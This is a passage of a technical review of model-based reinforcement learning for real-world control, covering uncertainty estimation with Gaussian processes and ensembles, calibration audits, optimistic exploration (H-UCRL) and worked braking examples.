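The same researchers also tested several difficulties at once. They used two model-free algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, which were among the strongest at the time on simulated control tasks. Each algorithm trained for 30,000 episodes on each of the four tasks, with five random seeds. In the combined test, they added these disturbances:

- delays to actions, observations and rewards
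- noise in actions and observations
- sensors that got stuck or dropped out
- irrelevant extra state variables
- a physical parameter that varied between episodes
- at the harder levels, actions that the agent had to repeat

For the easy level, the researchers chose mild settings at which the algorithms still came close to the best performance under each difficulty alone. For example, actions and observations arrived three steps late, and a sensor had a 1% chance of getting stuck for a single step. The table gives the average returns in the combined test, rounded to whole numbers.

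| Task | Algorithm | No added difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | D4PG | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Cart and pole | DMPO | 859 | 464 | 156 | 138 |
| Two-legged walker | D4PG | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Two-legged walker | DMPO | 978 | 474 | 65 | 63 |
| Four-legged robot | D4PG | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Four-legged robot | DMPO | 998 | 568 | 180 | 145 |
| Humanoid | D4PG | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |
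| Humanoid | DMPO | 788 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four-legged robot, the most stable body, coped best with the easy level, while the humanoid, the least stable, almost stopped walking. Poor performance also affected the next stage, which used logs from the easy level to train other agents offline. The humanoid's policy was too poor to produce useful data, and agents trained on the cart-and-pole and walker logs didn't perform reasonably well either.

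These results are a reason not to test difficulties one at a time, but they provide little evidence about the three challenges in particular. The combined test left out safety constraints. It included one part of robustness, the varying physical parameter, but mixed it with delays and faulty sensors. The score didn't measure data efficiency, and 30,000 episodes is far more than most real machines could supply.

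The drop also doesn't prove that the difficulties make each other worse. The easy level combined nine separate disturbances. If each alone cut the return by 5%, the losses would add up to 45%, and D4PG lost 44% on the cart-and-pole task. Its 89% loss on the humanoid would need about 10% from each, which is harder to reconcile with "close to the best" but not impossible. The researchers would have had to compare the combined loss with the sum of the separate losses to tell whether the difficulties made each other worse.

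The paper's comparison of D4PG and DMPO does not settle whether the faster learner is also more reliable, because its results and conclusion disagree about which algorithm is more stable. D4PG had lower regret on all four tasks. According to the results section, it was also more stable after convergence on every task except the cart and pole, but according to the conclusion, DMPO was significantly more stable. The contradiction may come from an error in the definition of instability. The text defines it as the share of episodes below a threshold, but the printed formula counts those at or above it.

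### Do the difficulties add up or multiply?

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call their challenges independent. This is reasonable for testing, since their software can switch most of them on separately. But if they mean that the challenges don't cause one another, this conflicts with their own point that cautious exploration leaves an agent with narrow data.

Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, argue that such difficulties can multiply. They criticise existing benchmarks, including the one by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, for treating disturbances as independent and offering no way to measure how they interact. Their example is a robot with a loose wheel that drifts off its planned route. The robot could be wrong about where it is, or its wheels could be responding differently from usual. To work out its position, it needs to know how its wheels respond, and vice versa.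 Banerjee and Goan call this circular problem the "epistemic trap".

One experiment tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker. An agent was trained under normal conditions, then had some of its sensors hidden, its dynamics changed (by delaying its actions or making its torso heavier), or both. In one severe case, hiding sensors cut performance by 19% and changing the dynamics cut it by 27%. Doing both cut it by 77%, much more than the 46% expected from adding the two losses.

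That case was unusual. Across 120 configurations, the combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13%. The share was about 23% when the change involved a delay and about 9% when it didn't. In the worst configuration, the excess reached 52% of normal performance. An engineer who added the separate losses would therefore estimate the combined loss roughly correctly or too high in most configurations, but far too low in a few. Those few may matter more than the average if the machine can hurt someone.

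Banerjee and Goan also propose a number, κ, to warn when an agent is in the trap. In theory, κ is the mutual information between the state and the dynamics, which measures how much learning about one would reveal about the other. This is too hard to compute, so they use the sum of two separate uncertainty scores instead, which can be high even when the two uncertainties are unrelated. One of the scores also contains a term that multiplies the delay by the share of hidden sensors, so κ rises in the combined condition partly because of how they defined it. κ may still be a useful alarm, but it isn't independent evidence of an interaction.

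They propose that when κ is high, the agent should stop pursuing its task and make small test movements until it finds the fault. They haven't yet tested this as a complete system. On a real robot, the test movements would use up trials and carry some risk of their own, especially if the robot has to make them with a loose wheel.

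## How can a learned model say what it does not know?

To account for gaps in its knowledge, an agent needs a model that estimates how uncertain each prediction is and distinguishes uncertainty caused by noise from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. Curi uses two kinds of model that can do this, Gaussian processes and ensembles of neural networks. Researchers can prove more about Gaussian processes, but ensembles work better for large systems.

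### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process makes predictions by comparing a new situation with recorded ones. The designer chooses a *kernel*, a function $k(z,z')$ that scores how similar two state-action pairs $z$ and $z'$ are. After $n$ recorded transitions with outcomes $y$, the prediction for a new pair $z$ has the mean and variance

$$\mu(z)=k_n(z)^\top(K_n+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

$$\sigma^2(z)=k(z,z)-k_n(z)^\top(K_n+\lambda I)^{-1}k_n(z).$$

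Here $k_n(z)$ lists the similarity between $z$ and each recorded pair, $K_n$ holds the similarities among the recorded pairs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that allows for noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the recorded outcomes. The variance is $k(z,z)$ before the agent has any data, and falls as the agent records more pairs similar to $z$. A state usually has several components, so Curi fits one Gaussian process to each.

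Suppose a car has recorded a single stop, with $k(z,z)=1$ and λ = 0.01. For another stop at the same speed on the same road, the variance drops from 1 to about 0.01. For a stop with a similarity of 0.5, it drops only to about 0.75, and for a stop with a similarity of 0, it stays at 1. Epistemic uncertainty should likewise be low near the data and high away from them.

But the outcomes $y$ don't appear in the formula for the variance. If the car takes twice the predicted distance to stop, the variance is the same as if the prediction had been perfect, unless the designer refits the kernel to the data. The uncertainty estimate is therefore only as reliable as the kernel. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, add that Gaussian processes can learn from little data but scale poorly to many dimensions.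 Common kernels also assume smooth dynamics, which doesn't suit a robot whose foot suddenly hits the ground.

### Probabilistic ensembles

In a probabilistic ensemble of the kind that Chua and colleagues describe, each neural network $i$ takes a state and an action and outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\upsilon_i^2$ for the next state. For a single state component with recorded outcome $y$, training minimises

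$$\frac{(y-\mu_i)^2}{\upsilon_i^2}+\log \upsilon_i^2,$$

summed over the data. A network can reduce the first term by predicting more accurately or by increasing its variance. The logarithm makes a large variance costly, so the best variance is the typical squared error that remains. With enough data, this is the noise.

The networks also have to differ from one another. Chua and colleagues train each network on its own dataset, drawn with replacement from the recorded transitions, so some transitions appear several times and others not at all. Curi gets a similar effect by giving every transition a random weight for each network, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. About 37% of the weights are zero, and those transitions have no effect on that network's training. The networks still learn nearly the same function where data are plentiful, but their predictions tend to spread out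 where there are none, because nothing in the training forces them to match. Chua and colleagues found five networks sufficient in all their experiments.

To combine $M$ networks, one can pick a network at random and draw an outcome from its prediction. The variance of that outcome splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{total variance}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\upsilon_i^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2,$$

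where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The average of the predicted variances estimates the noise (aleatoric uncertainty), and the spread of the means estimates the missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). The split itself is arithmetic, but the labels are an interpretation. They are right only if each network has learned the noise correctly and the networks really do disagree where data are missing. For the spread, Curi divides by $M-1$ instead of $M$, the usual correction for a small sample.

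### A braking example

Suppose that a car approaches an obstacle 45 m ahead, at a speed from which it has rarely braked. Five networks each predict its stopping distance, and all of them put the standard deviation of the noise at 0.5 m. (A real dynamics model would predict the car's state a fraction of a second ahead and repeat this many times. The example compresses the whole stop into one prediction.)

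The networks predict 38, 40, 41, 43 and 48 m, with a mean of 42 m. The squared differences from the mean add to 58, and dividing by four gives a variance of 14.5 and a standard deviation of 3.8 m. The noise contributes a variance of 0.25, so about 98% of the total variance comes from disagreement between the networks. The car then makes more stops from this speed on an empty road, and the designer retrains the networks.

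| | Little data | More data |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions (m) | 38, 40, 41, 43, 48 | 41, 42, 42, 42, 43 |
| Mean | 42 m | 42 m |
| Standard deviation of the disagreement | 3.8 m | 0.7 m |
| Mean ± two standard deviations of disagreement | 34.4 to 49.6 m | 40.6 to 43.4 m |
| Upper limit with two standard deviations of noise added | 50.6 m | 44.4 m |
| Does the car stop within 45 m, even at the upper limit? | No | Yes |

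In both cases, the mean prediction is that the car will stop with 3 m to spare. A cautious agent would brake this late only if it had the data from the extra stops.

### The plausible set and the second controller

The range from 34.4 to 49.6 m is a small example of what Curi calls the set of *plausible models*. It contains every function $\tilde f$ that stays close enough to the mean prediction at every state-action pair $z$:

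$$|\tilde f(z)-\mu(z)|\le\beta\,\sigma(z).$$

If the state has several components, the condition applies to each one. σ is the standard deviation of the epistemic uncertainty alone, and β sets the width of the range (it was 2 for the car). When β is zero, only the mean model is plausible. The set of plausible models is larger than the ensemble, since 49.6 m is in the range although no network predicts more than 48 m.

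To plan for the best or worst plausible model, an agent would have to search through infinitely many functions while also searching for a good policy. Curi describes this joint search as usually intractable and avoids it by writing every plausible model as

$$\tilde f(z)=\mu(z)+\beta\,\sigma(z)\,\eta(z),\qquad -1\le\eta(z)\le 1.$$

In the example with little data, η = 1 gives a stopping distance of 49.6 m, η = −1 gives 34.4 m, and η = 0.79 gives the fifth network's 48 m. To choose a model is now to choose η, which takes a state and an action as input and returns a few bounded numbers. That makes it the same kind of object as a policy. Curi treats it as a second, imagined controller (a "hallucination policy") that acts only inside the model. Each simulated step then goes as follows:

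1. The real policy π picks an action.
2. The model predicts a mean next state μ and an uncertainty σ.
3. The imagined controller η moves the prediction anywhere within βσ of the mean.
4. The simulation adds random noise, and the result is the next state.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train both controllers, and only π runs on the real machine. Training both makes the problem larger. For a legged robot with 12 joint commands and a state of 45 numbers, the algorithm has to choose 57 numbers at every step instead of 12.

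The same formula can address all three challenges, depending on which objective η is chosen to optimize. $J(\pi,\eta)$ is the return in the model, and $C(\pi,\eta)$ is the penalty for breaking constraints.

- For data efficiency, η helps the policy: $\max_\pi\max_\eta J(\pi,\eta)$. The agent tries whatever would work well if the facts it doesn't know turned out in its favour. Either they do, or the agent learns that they don't.
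- For robustness, η works against the policy: $\max_\pi\min_\eta J(\pi,\eta)$. The agent looks for a policy that still does well under the least favourable plausible model.
- For safety, η tries to break the constraints. The agent goes ahead only if $\max_\eta C(\pi,\eta)$ stays within the limit.

Curi's three algorithms can't simply run together, because the same uncertainty can lead to opposite decisions. An optimistic agent plans for a possible stopping distance of 34.4 m and tries the late stop, while a pessimistic one plans for 49.6 m and doesn't. Someone has to decide when to use each approach, for example optimism on an empty test track and pessimism in traffic.

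The rewriting also makes the search practical, but not exact. Reinforcement learning algorithms often settle on a good solution that is not the best one. If the training of η fails to find the most harmful model, a plan can pass a safety check that it should have failed. The worst model may also be physically implausible, because η can assign a different error to every state. For example, it could give the car strong brakes at 50 km/h and weak ones at 49. Curi shows that it is enough to consider errors that change smoothly from state to state, but how smoothly depends on the machine.

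### What averaging loses

According to Curi, many practical methods average over both kinds of uncertainty and choose the policy with the best expected return, rather than searching over plausible models.

A comparison with a second car shows what this loses. All five networks predict 42 m for the second car, but the road is so uneven that the noise has a standard deviation of 3.8 m, and the car overshoots 45 m in about 22% of stops. For the original car, if each network is equally likely to be right, the average risk is 20%, because only the network that predicts 48 m implies a collision. The two cars have nearly the same mean, total variance and risk of collision.

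Over repeated stops, though, the two cars face different risks. In ten late stops, the car on the uneven road has a 91% chance of at least one collision, and more data won't reduce that risk because the road stays uneven. The original car will either collide every time, with a 20% chance, or never collide, with an 80% chance. A test stop on an empty road would show which. If the penalty for a collision is large enough, an agent that averages will avoid late stops with either car, so averaging isn't always reckless. But it gives the agent no reason to make the test stop with only the original car.

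Chua and colleagues' own planning method simulates many copies of the robot, each following predictions from one network at a time. If each copy keeps its network for the whole simulation, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty remain separable. But the planner then averages the reward over all copies, so the separation does not affect which action it picks. Chua and colleagues noted that epistemic uncertainty would be especially useful for directing exploration, but left this for future work.

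In another version, each copy switches to a randomly chosen network at every step. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes a system look more random than it is. In the paper's example of a simple random walk, the disagreement between networks enters the simulation as if it were noise and builds up from step to step. The paper's method instead combines the networks into a single estimate of the real noise and separately tracks how much information the simulation has lost.

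### The set has to contain the truth

Planning for the worst plausible model protects the car only if the plausible set includes the behavior of its real brakes. Curi acknowledges this as the main objection to the whole approach. The guarantees assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics stay within βσ of the mean for all states, actions and episodes at once. If they don't, the uncertainty no longer provably guides exploration or ensures robustness or safety.

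For Gaussian processes, mathematicians have proved that this holds for a single state component if β grows with the number of observations $n$ as

$$\beta_n=B+\frac{R}{\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)+2\gamma_n}.$$

$B$ is an upper limit on the complexity of the true dynamics, as measured by the kernel. $R$ is the noise level, and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ observations could provide about the dynamics. An extension covers dynamics with several components. But the designer has to choose a suitable kernel and know $B$ in advance, which requires knowledge of dynamics that are supposed to be unknown.

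Neural networks come with no such guarantee, so Curi corrects their uncertainty after training. The method follows *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019), which calls a model calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. A weather forecast that gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but it isn't useful because it doesn't show which days are more likely to be wet. A good model must also be *sharp*, with probabilities close to 0 or 1 where the data justify them. Malik and colleagues argue that calibration matters more than sharpness for planning.

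Their procedure fits into the usual learning loop:

1. The agent collects new transitions and sets some of them aside.
2. It trains the model on the rest.
3. It checks how often the outcomes it set aside fall below each predicted percentile.
4. It learns a correction that brings the predicted percentiles into line with these frequencies, and plans with the corrected model.

Curi uses a simple correction that multiplies σ by one number for each state component. Suppose only 34% of the held-out stops fall within one predicted standard deviation, where a calibrated model with bell-shaped errors would have 68%. The correction then multiplies σ by about 2.3. In the braking example with more data, this raises the upper limit from 44.4 m to about 46 m, and the late stop that had passed the check now fails it.

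Malik and colleagues tested recalibration on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where their agent needed 50% fewer samples than Chua and colleagues' method, the best until then. They also tested it on an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and uses confidence bounds to decide which to explore. Recalibration raised the algorithm's total reward on a set of census data from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200, but made almost no difference on synthetic data that matched the algorithm's assumptions. The correction seems to help most where the original model's error estimates are wrong.

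Still, this kind of calibration is much weaker than what Curi's guarantees need. It concerns how often predictions are right across a dataset, whereas the plausible set has to contain the true dynamics everywhere. A model could be right on 95% of held-out stops and have all its misses on wet leaves. The held-out data also come from earlier policies, and the next policy may reach different states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is worse than in ordinary prediction because a policy searches for the actions with the highest predicted return, so it can find places where the model overestimates that return. This is called *model exploitation*. A few overconfident predictions can therefore determine what the agent does, even if they hardly affect an average.

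### How far off are real ensembles?

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured this for a published system called RWM-U. The system learns the dynamics of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and trains walking policies inside the learned model. Its five output heads each make a separate prediction, and the system subtracts their disagreement from the reward to keep the policy away from unfamiliar states.

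The disagreement ranked errors well. After 100 simulated steps, or two seconds, its rank correlation with the real error was 0.90. But it was far too small, so only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, instead of 68%. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 for predictions one step ahead, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps. The model may have been trained on the same recordings that Singh used for the test, so it could do worse on new ones.

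Singh found several causes. The five heads disagreed too little even at the first step, before any error had built up. They share 89% of their parameters, so they can disagree only about what the shared part has already extracted from the data. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, but still far too confident. The system also feeds the average prediction back to all the heads after each step, which keeps their simulated runs from drifting apart. When each head continued from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

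The predicted noise was even further off. Each head's own standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than its error one step ahead. RWM-U doesn't train it with the loss shown earlier. It draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and penalises the squared distance from the recorded outcome. On average this penalty equals

$$(\mu-y)^2+\upsilon^2,$$

which is smallest when the predicted variance is zero, however noisy the robot is. An earlier report on the same system, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), found that all four models it compared were overconfident about noise by between one and four orders of magnitude. On artificial data with known noise, the standard loss recovered the right level. On the robot's data it stopped the collapse, but the predicted noise then barely changed from one situation to another.

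Rescaling partly fixed the problem. Singh fitted one multiplier for each prediction length on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. At every length tested, the share of outcomes within one standard deviation came to within ten percentage points of the target. But at 100 steps, 84% of outcomes fell within two standard deviations instead of 95%, because very large errors, which matter most for safety, were more common than they would be under a bell curve.

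This only partly applies to Curi's method. The factor grows from 6.6 to 42 largely because of feeding the average back, whereas in Curi's method the imagined controller η can push a simulated run further from the mean at every step. The plausible set therefore needs the right scale only one step ahead. But RWM-U's scale was wrong even one step ahead, and with β = 2 its plausible set would usually not contain the true value. The audit used simulated data from one robot with one gait on flat ground, so other ensembles may be better or worse.

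Some uses of uncertainty need only the ranking. Frauenknecht and colleagues stop each simulated run as soon as the disagreement exceeds a chosen threshold, so that the policy learns only from the part of the model that seems reliable. If every disagreement were ten times too small, a threshold ten times lower would stop the runs at the same points. A plausible set also needs the correct scale, since its width is supposed to be a distance in metres or degrees.

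### Do ensembles notice unfamiliar states?

Even a good ranking can become unreliable on inputs unlike the training data. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance takes arbitrary values on such inputs. Disagreement between networks should make up for this, but it is not guaranteed to.

Charpentier and colleagues compared four ways of estimating uncertainty on three small simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a spacecraft. Besides ensembles, they tested:

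- *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its prediction changes
- *deep kernel learning*, in which a network condenses the state and a Gaussian process makes the prediction
- *posterior networks*, which estimate how much training data lay near the current state and become less certain where there was little.

One test of whether the agents could detect unfamiliar states replaced the state with pure random noise. Deep kernel learning and posterior networks detected the change very well, while dropout and ensembles did poorly. This is a serious result for ensembles, since random noise ought to be easy to recognise as unfamiliar. During training, only the posterior networks became more certain as they gathered experience, while the uncertainty of the other three methods rose or failed to settle.

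However, these agents predicted future reward, so their training targets changed as they improved. That alone could keep the networks from agreeing. A dynamics model's targets are the recorded next states, which don't change. Deep kernel learning also doesn't separate noise from missing knowledge, which is a drawback for Curi's purpose.

In the dissertation *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger (2026) still describes ensembles as the de facto standard, and looks for ways to improve them or reduce the computation they need. Zanger argues that the quality of the differences between members matters as well as the number of members. Small ensembles whose members had different designs explored difficult environments better than larger ensembles whose members shared one design. This fits Singh's finding that heads with a shared core disagree too little.

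Zanger also analysed *random network distillation*, a popular alternative that takes less compute. It trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed, and uses the imitation error as the measure of uncertainty, since the error should be large for inputs that the network hasn't been trained on. Zanger proved that, in an idealised mathematical setting, this error is equivalent to the disagreement of an ensemble. The result supports using the method when training five networks would take too much compute, but it also suggests that the method won't correct the errors that ensembles make.

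Tests of detection can mislead. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learned model's errors usually rise towards the end of an episode. If an experimenter introduces a fault halfway through and compares the errors before and after, the detector may seem to work even when the fault has no effect. Comparing the errors with those from undisturbed episodes corrects for this rise. Singh made a similar check by holding the simulated run and the step number fixed. The correlation between disagreement and error was still 0.42, so disagreement did carry information about error, though less than the headline figure of 0.90 suggests.

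In models that work from camera images, disagreement can also fall while the error grows. These models condense each image into a short list of numbers and predict how that list will change. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained such models on four simulated tasks and started 50-step simulations from the states with the most and the least disagreement. In the runs that started from unfamiliar, high-disagreement states, disagreement quickly fell to the level of the familiar ones, while the error kept growing. These runs had drifted back towards situations that were common in training. A model simulating a car that brakes on ice, for example, might after a few steps continue the stop as if the road were dry asphalt.

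The models also overestimated the reward in these runs, probably because the situations they saw often in training were often successful ones. In a comparison on one task, an ensemble that predicted directly measured quantities did better, in that its disagreement stayed high as its predictions became unstable. Berger and colleagues regard the plots of the drift as observations rather than definitive findings. But they measured the mismatch between error and disagreement on all four tasks, with five training runs for each, and found it in both versions of the model they tested.

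### Errors that all the networks share

Disagreement can reveal an error only if the networks make different mistakes. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore treat it as a sign of model error only for models flexible enough to represent the real dynamics. Suppose a car's true stopping distance is $v^2/10$ metres at a speed of $v$ metres per second, but the designer uses models that can fit only straight lines. Trained on speeds between 10 and 20, all five would predict about 70 m at a speed of 30, when the true distance is 90 m. Because the models agree, the plausible set would be narrow but would exclude the true distance, and more data from the same speeds would make it narrower.

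Large neural networks can fit more than straight lines, so missing inputs are probably a more common cause of shared errors. Curi assumes that the agent measures the full state without error. Suppose half the cars in a fleet have worn brakes and stop in 46 m, the rest stop in 40 m, and no sensor records the wear. Every network learns to predict 43 m with a noise of 3 m. The networks agree almost perfectly, so the model has hardly any epistemic uncertainty, and the car appears to stop short of an obstacle at 45 m. But the apparent noise is a fixed difference between cars, so those with worn brakes will hit the obstacle every time.

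Adding two standard deviations of noise would raise the limit to 49 m and protect the cars with worn brakes, but it would restrict the others needlessly. More data from the fleet wouldn't help unless the model also had a memory of each car's recent stops. Luis Goncalves (2025), in *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, treats hidden state as a separate challenge and gives agents this sort of memory. The memory is based on the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something that sensors can't measure directly. After every observation, it updates both an estimate of the hidden state and the uncertainty of that estimate. These agents did especially well on tasks that required reasoning about uncertainty. However, they were model-free, so getting the same protection in Curi's framework would require making the plausible set depend on the car's history as well as its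 current state.

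## Can knowing what is unknown reduce the data needed?

An agent can use its epistemic uncertainty to learn from fewer trials in two ways. On the real system, it can choose actions that teach it something useful. Inside the learned model, it can train only where the predictions are likely to be right. H-UCRL, Curi's algorithm for data efficiency, takes the first approach, and it beat simpler exploration strategies on several simulated tasks. The second approach has worked on hardware, where a small unicycle robot took 11 minutes to learn to race around a track.

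### Three ways to choose the next policy

After each episode, a model-based agent has to choose its next policy while many different models still fit its data. Let $J(f,\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π if the true dynamics were $f$. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, compare three strategies:

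- *Greedy planning* maximises the average return over the plausible models. PILCO did this in 2011 with Gaussian processes, and Chua and colleagues' method, PETS, did it in 2018 with ensembles.
- *Thompson sampling* draws one plausible model at random before each episode and plans as if it were true.
- *Optimism* looks for the policy and the plausible model that together give the highest return.

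In the earlier example, a car's five networks predict stopping distances of 38, 40, 41, 43 and 48 m for an obstacle 45 m away. Suppose the obstacle is a block of foam on a test track. A late stop earns a reward of 1 if the car stops before the foam and −10 if it hits it, while an early stop earns 0.

| Strategy | Objective | Does the car try the late stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy planning | $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_f[J(f,\pi)]$ | Never |
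| Thompson sampling | $\max_\pi J(f_n,\pi)$ for one random model $f_n$ | In 80% of episodes, until it has data |
| Optimism | $\max_\pi \max_f J(f,\pi)$ | Immediately |

If each network is equally likely to be right, the late stop has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. The greedy agent therefore avoids it and never finds out whether it would have worked. If one late stop shows whether it works, the optimistic agent has an 80% chance of earning 1 in each of 100 episodes and a 20% chance of losing 10 once, for an expected total of 78. Exploration is worthwhile only if enough episodes remain to use what the agent learns, and with fewer than three left, the greedy agent's choice is better.

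A greedy agent still explores a little because of random noise and imperfect optimisation, but Curi and colleagues show how it can get stuck even in a one-step problem. In their example, a Gaussian process predicts a reward of zero for any action the agent hasn't tried. The first action that earns more than zero then looks better than all the untried ones, so the agent repeats it indefinitely, even if a much better action exists. Greedy planning provably works for some systems, however, such as those with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

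### How H-UCRL works

H-UCRL stands for Hallucinated Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning. It makes the optimistic search practical by training the imagined controller η, which can move each prediction anywhere within the plausible range, alongside the real policy π. Each episode has five steps:

1. The agent fits its model to all the transitions it has recorded.
2. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains π and η together to maximise the return in the model. The real policy pays the usual costs for its actions, but η acts for free. The algorithm also learns a *critic*, a function that estimates the future return from each state.
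3. During the episode, a planner refines the next few actions at every time step. It starts from the learned policies and uses the critic to estimate the rewards beyond its short planning horizon.
4. The robot carries out only the real action.
5. The agent adds the new transitions to its data.

The planner in step 3 uses the robot's true state at every time step, so errors in the model affect it less than they affect a policy trained only in simulation. However, Curi and colleagues describe this kind of planning as too slow for real-time use, so a fast robot would probably have to rely on the learned policy alone.

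### What the regret bound promises

Curi proves that, with high probability, the regret of H-UCRL over $N$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most

$$R_N\le O\left(L_r\,C^H\beta_N^H\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{N\,\Gamma_N}\right).$$

- $L_r$ limits how quickly the reward can change as the state or action changes.
- $C$ combines similar limits for the dynamics, the model's uncertainty and the policies. It is always greater than 1.
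- $\beta_N$ is the width of the plausible set.
- $\Gamma_N$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. It is the largest total of squared uncertainties that the model could encounter in $N$ episodes. If each observation also teaches the model about many other states, $\Gamma_N$ stays small.

If the whole expression grows more slowly than $N$, the average regret per episode falls towards zero, and the agent eventually performs almost as well as the best policy.

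The proof also shows why optimism can save data. If the plausible set contains the true dynamics, the optimistic plan's predicted return is at least as high as the best policy's return. An episode's regret is therefore at most the gap between the predicted and actual returns. A large gap means that the real run departed from the plan, which can only happen if the agent passed through states where the model was uncertain. So an episode with high regret provides data about those states.

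The powers of $H$ appear because a small departure from the plan can grow at every later step. They make the bound useless for predicting how many trials an agent needs. For example, if $C\beta_N$ were only 2, an episode of 400 steps would give a factor of $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$. If the return per episode lies between 0 and 400, the regret can't exceed 400 per episode. Ignoring the other factors, the bound would be no tighter than this limit until the agent had completed more than $10^{235}$ episodes.

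For Gaussian processes with a common smooth kernel, Curi proves that the bound eventually grows more slowly than $N$. There is no such proof for neural networks, which the larger experiments use. Curi also shows that the exponential factor would shrink to a square root if the designer knew in advance how sharply the true dynamics can change, and treats the factor as a tradeoff for an algorithm that people can run. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether H-UCRL saves data in practice.

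### When optimism helped in simulation

Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with greedy planning and Thompson sampling on simulated tasks. All three used ensembles of five networks, so they differed mainly in how they explored. The reward was a score for the state minus a penalty for using the motors, and the researchers varied the size of the penalty.

The clearest result came from a pendulum that starts hanging down, where the agent earns a reward only when the pendulum is nearly upright and moving slowly. If movement is penalized, small movements bring a penalty and no reward, so an agent can settle for doing nothing. Without a penalty, all three methods swung the pendulum up. With a penalty of 0.1, greedy planning succeeded only sometimes, and at 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the ensemble with a Gaussian process.

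Curi's dissertation describes H-UCRL's first episodes with the 0.2 penalty. After the first episode, the agent had data only from near the bottom, but it planned a route to the top. It tried this plan in the second episode and failed. In the fourth, it reached the top but couldn't brake, because it had no data from there. After six episodes, the agent's actual movement almost matched its plan.

On a cart-and-pole task, H-UCRL found a way to swing up the pole after five episodes with a penalty of 0.2. Thompson sampling found one in only one run, after the 35th episode.

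Optimism made no difference on two tasks with a seven-jointed robot arm, reaching for a target and pushing an object. In both, the reward rises steadily as the arm or object gets closer to the target, so the agent can tell which movements help. When the researchers changed the reaching task to give a significant reward only near the target, H-UCRL did better, especially with larger penalties. It also learned faster on HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, at every penalty tested.

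The penalties favor optimism because they discourage the random movements that greedy agents rely on to explore. They have a realistic basis, since real motors use energy and wear out. But HalfCheetah is stronger evidence because H-UCRL performed best there even without a penalty. Each result was an average over only five training runs, and none of the experiments used a real robot.

### Why Thompson sampling failed

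Thompson sampling should also explore well in theory, so Curi and colleagues investigated why it failed on the pendulum. They tested several explanations:

- The agent might have been exploiting errors in the model it sampled. In that case, its simulated returns would have been high, but they were low too.
- The networks might have agreed too much. But their uncertainty about the next step was as high as in H-UCRL, or higher.
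- Five networks might have been too few. The researchers tried 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. With a penalty of 0.1, the ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 each succeeded in one run out of five. With 0.2, none did.
- The random weighting of the training data might have made the networks inconsistent. Removing it changed little.
- Ensembles might have been a poor way to represent the plausible models. Thompson sampling also failed at every penalty above zero with two approximations to a Gaussian process, while optimism succeeded with both.

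In the last and most informative experiment, the researchers saved the models from an H-UCRL run after one, five and ten episodes, then trained a separate policy on each of the five networks. After one episode, an optimistic policy could already achieve a swing-up in simulation, but no policy trained on a single network could. With a penalty of 0.1, one of the single-network policies achieved a swing-up after ten episodes, but with a penalty of 0.2, none did.

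Curi and colleagues suspect that different networks make favourable predictions for different parts of the movement. H-UCRL can use one network's favourable prediction for the start of the swing and another's for the end, while Thompson sampling has to use the same network throughout. An ensemble would need $5^{10}$ members, or nearly ten million, to represent every way of choosing one of five predictions at each of ten steps. However, a combination of favourable predictions may not match any real pendulum, and the agent then has to use a trial to find that out.

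### A simpler form of optimism

Training η takes a lot of computation when the state has many components, so researchers have looked for versions that need less. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) uses one as a baseline. At each simulated step, this version draws several random values of η and keeps the next state with the highest immediate reward. If rewards are rare, nearly all the candidates will score zero, so it can't plan ahead as the original does. A poor result for "H-UCRL" may therefore depend on which version the researchers used.

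Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, remove the imagined controller altogether. They plan with the mean model and add a bonus for uncertainty to the reward:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda_n\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\right].$$

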